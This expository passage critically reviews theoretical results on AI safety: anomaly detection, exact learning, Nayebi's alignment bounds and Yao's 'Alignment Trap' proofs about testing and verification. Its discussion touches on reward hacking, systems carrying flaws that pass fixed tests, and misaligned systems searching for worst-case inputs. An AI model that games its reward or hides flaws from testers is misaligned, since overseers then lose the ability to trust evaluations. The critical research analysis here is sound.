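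Another participant proposes to shut a system down whenever its input is unfamiliar. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its training inputs, would measure unfamiliarity by how badly it compresses a new input. A factory robot that opened an emergency exit would stop, because its autoencoder would compress daylight and open sky badly. But a new machine on the factory floor might compress well and still require behaviour that the robot never learned. Garov and Chaudhuri's theorem makes this difficulty precise by showing that a detector has no guarantee without assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

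### The case for exact learning

György and colleagues argue that the builders of general-purpose AI should stop aiming for a low average error. The builders don't know the test distribution Q, so their system would need a low error under every Q. If the system is wrong on even one input, its error is 1 under the Q that always picks that input. The system would therefore have to be right on every input, a goal that Dana Angluin studied in 1988 as *exact learning*.

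They propose this goal for deductive reasoning, where rules determine the correct answer. They accept that it is unattainable where only data define the answer, as in image recognition.

Their main theorem shows why a sample from the training distribution may not be enough to identify the correct labelling function. Suppose two possible functions disagree with probability p under that distribution. With probability at least 1/2, a sample of fewer than 1/(2p) examples contains no input on which they disagree. The learner then has to guess between them, so for at least one of the two functions, it has a probability of at least 1/4 of failing to identify that function when it is correct.

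For example, one rule returns 1 if the first of two 32-bit numbers is at least as large as the second, and another returns 1 only if the first is larger. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens once in 2³² random pairs. A learner therefore needs at least about two billion random examples to tell them apart reliably. If it chooses the wrong rule, its error is close to 0 on random pairs but 1 on a distribution Q that contains only equal pairs.

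György and colleagues show that the symmetries of many standard learners prevent them from being biased toward the correct rule. If we swap the two numbers in every example and reverse every label, data from one rule become data from the other. A simple neural network with a suitable random initialization treats both versions alike, so without an example of two equal numbers it is equally likely to return either rule. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, this result gives a lower bound for a specific task and a specific kind of learner.

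The obstacle disappears if someone chooses the examples. A single pair of equal numbers separates the two rules. György and colleagues prove that one standard learner, the maximum-margin classifier, can learn any weighted-sum threshold rule on d binary features from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples. For two 32-bit numbers, that is at most 130 examples instead of billions. But whoever chooses the examples has to know the correct rule, and a set that suits one learner may not suit another.

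György and colleagues discuss several objections to making exactness the goal. One is that exactness is hard to verify. For example, a complete check of an unknown network that takes two 32-bit numbers as input requires 2⁶⁴ evaluations. They reply that the goal can guide research even where nobody can verify success. A more serious objection is that existing methods may remove most practical errors without a change of goal. They concede that newer models often fix the failures people report, and doubt only whether the improvement is fundamental.

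The theorem doesn't settle that doubt, because it doesn't establish how often users will send inputs that a model gets wrong. Exactness is worth the effort when an opponent can choose the inputs or a single error is catastrophic. For many other uses, a low error under a reasonable range of distributions would be enough.

### Rare states and reward hacking

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) models alignment as a conversation in which N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives until their expectations for each objective nearly agree. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world.

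Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, N agents with M objectives must exchange on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, where ε is the permitted disagreement. He calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle and concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The principle shares only its name with the no-free-lunch theorem about learners. The bound is modest unless M or N is enormous. For 1,000 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, it is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, up to a constant factor.

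Another bound is the main basis for a stronger claim, that reward hacking (earning a high reward in ways the designers did not intend) is "globally inevitable". The bound concerns agents who estimate each other's expectations from random samples. If their initial beliefs differ by a tiny amount ν, for example because they disagree only about one very rare state, then in the worst case they need on the order of 1/ν samples before their conversation starts. If ν is about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, even 100 states require around 10⁴³ samples.

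The proof correctly shows that a sample tends to miss rare inputs, but missing a state of probability e^(−100) has almost no effect on the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. Reward hacking requires two further premises that the proof does not contain: that the reward is wrong in some of the missed states, and that the trained system makes those states common by steering towards them. Both are plausible for a powerful optimizer.

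Nayebi also cites a bound for agents with unlimited computing power. The bound covers one class of protocols and contains a term proportional to Dν. That term is close to 0 when ν is e^(−D), so it matters only when the initial disagreement is much larger than in the sampling example.

His practical advice doesn't depend on failure being inevitable. He recommends concentrating oversight on the states where failure would be most harmful instead of covering all states evenly. The calculation with dangerous requests supports this, as long as people can identify the most harmful states. He also presents the bounds as limits on what to attempt, and describes alignment as tractable in principle when people keep the list of objectives short and exploit the structure of the task.

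### The "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims to prove that the safety of highly capable AI cannot be guaranteed. The argument assumes that capable systems can implement any function on a large finite set of inputs, that safety means no catastrophe on any input, that more error never means less risk, and that society tolerates less risk as systems become more powerful.

One theorem is that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all but is catastrophically unsafe on another input. In this theorem, the tests are fixed first, and the unsafe system is then built to pass them. If testers instead draw their tests at random after the system is finished, the limit of 3/n applies to every system, including one with a hidden flaw. A flaw is then likely to escape the tests only if it is rare on the tested distribution.

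Another theorem concerns learning from disasters. A random sample needs about three million examples to have a 95 percent chance of including an event with probability one in a million. Yao concludes that the necessary training data are unobtainable. That follows only if the data must be random draws from the world and the learner can't generalize from milder cases. Developers can also construct examples, as KataGo's developers did with ring positions, although their results show that constructed examples may prevent too few failures.

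Yao also argues from the rarity of safe systems. There are 2^(2ᵐ) functions of m yes-or-no inputs, so if only one is safe, the chance of picking it at random is less than one in 10³⁰⁰ for m = 10. But a learner doesn't pick functions at random. The counting learner found the right one of 256 functions from three examples because of its inductive bias, which a count of functions doesn't account for.

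In a related theorem, Yao claims that the safe settings of a network's parameters have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. Yao argues that arbitrarily small parameter changes can push a network's safety margin from above the required threshold to below it. But Yao also states in the proof that the margin varies continuously with the parameters. If the margin is strictly above the threshold, all sufficiently small changes therefore leave it there, and the safe set has positive measure. Yao's own experiment also suggests this, though it uses a different criterion of safety. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 0.01.

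The result on verification is sounder. Deciding whether an arbitrary system is safe on every input is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is always true, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for all formulas. But this is a worst-case result, and some systems are easy to verify, such as one that refuses every request. Developers might also design useful systems to be easier to verify.

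Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice, and replies that a capable, misaligned system would search for them. KataGo's defeats show that a search can find failures that years of ordinary play did not reveal, but in that case researchers had built a program to look for them. Yao assumes that the system is already misaligned, so the reply can't also be evidence that training produces misaligned systems.

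Yao suggests that high-impact systems need a failure rate of at most one in a billion, and calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about every 11.6 days. By the 3/n rule, testers could establish such a rate with three billion independent tests, which would take 35 days at 1,000 tests a second. If a computer can grade the tests, the main obstacle is the test distribution, which must either match deployment or differ from it by no more than a known amount. Running more tests from the wrong distribution doesn't meet either requirement.
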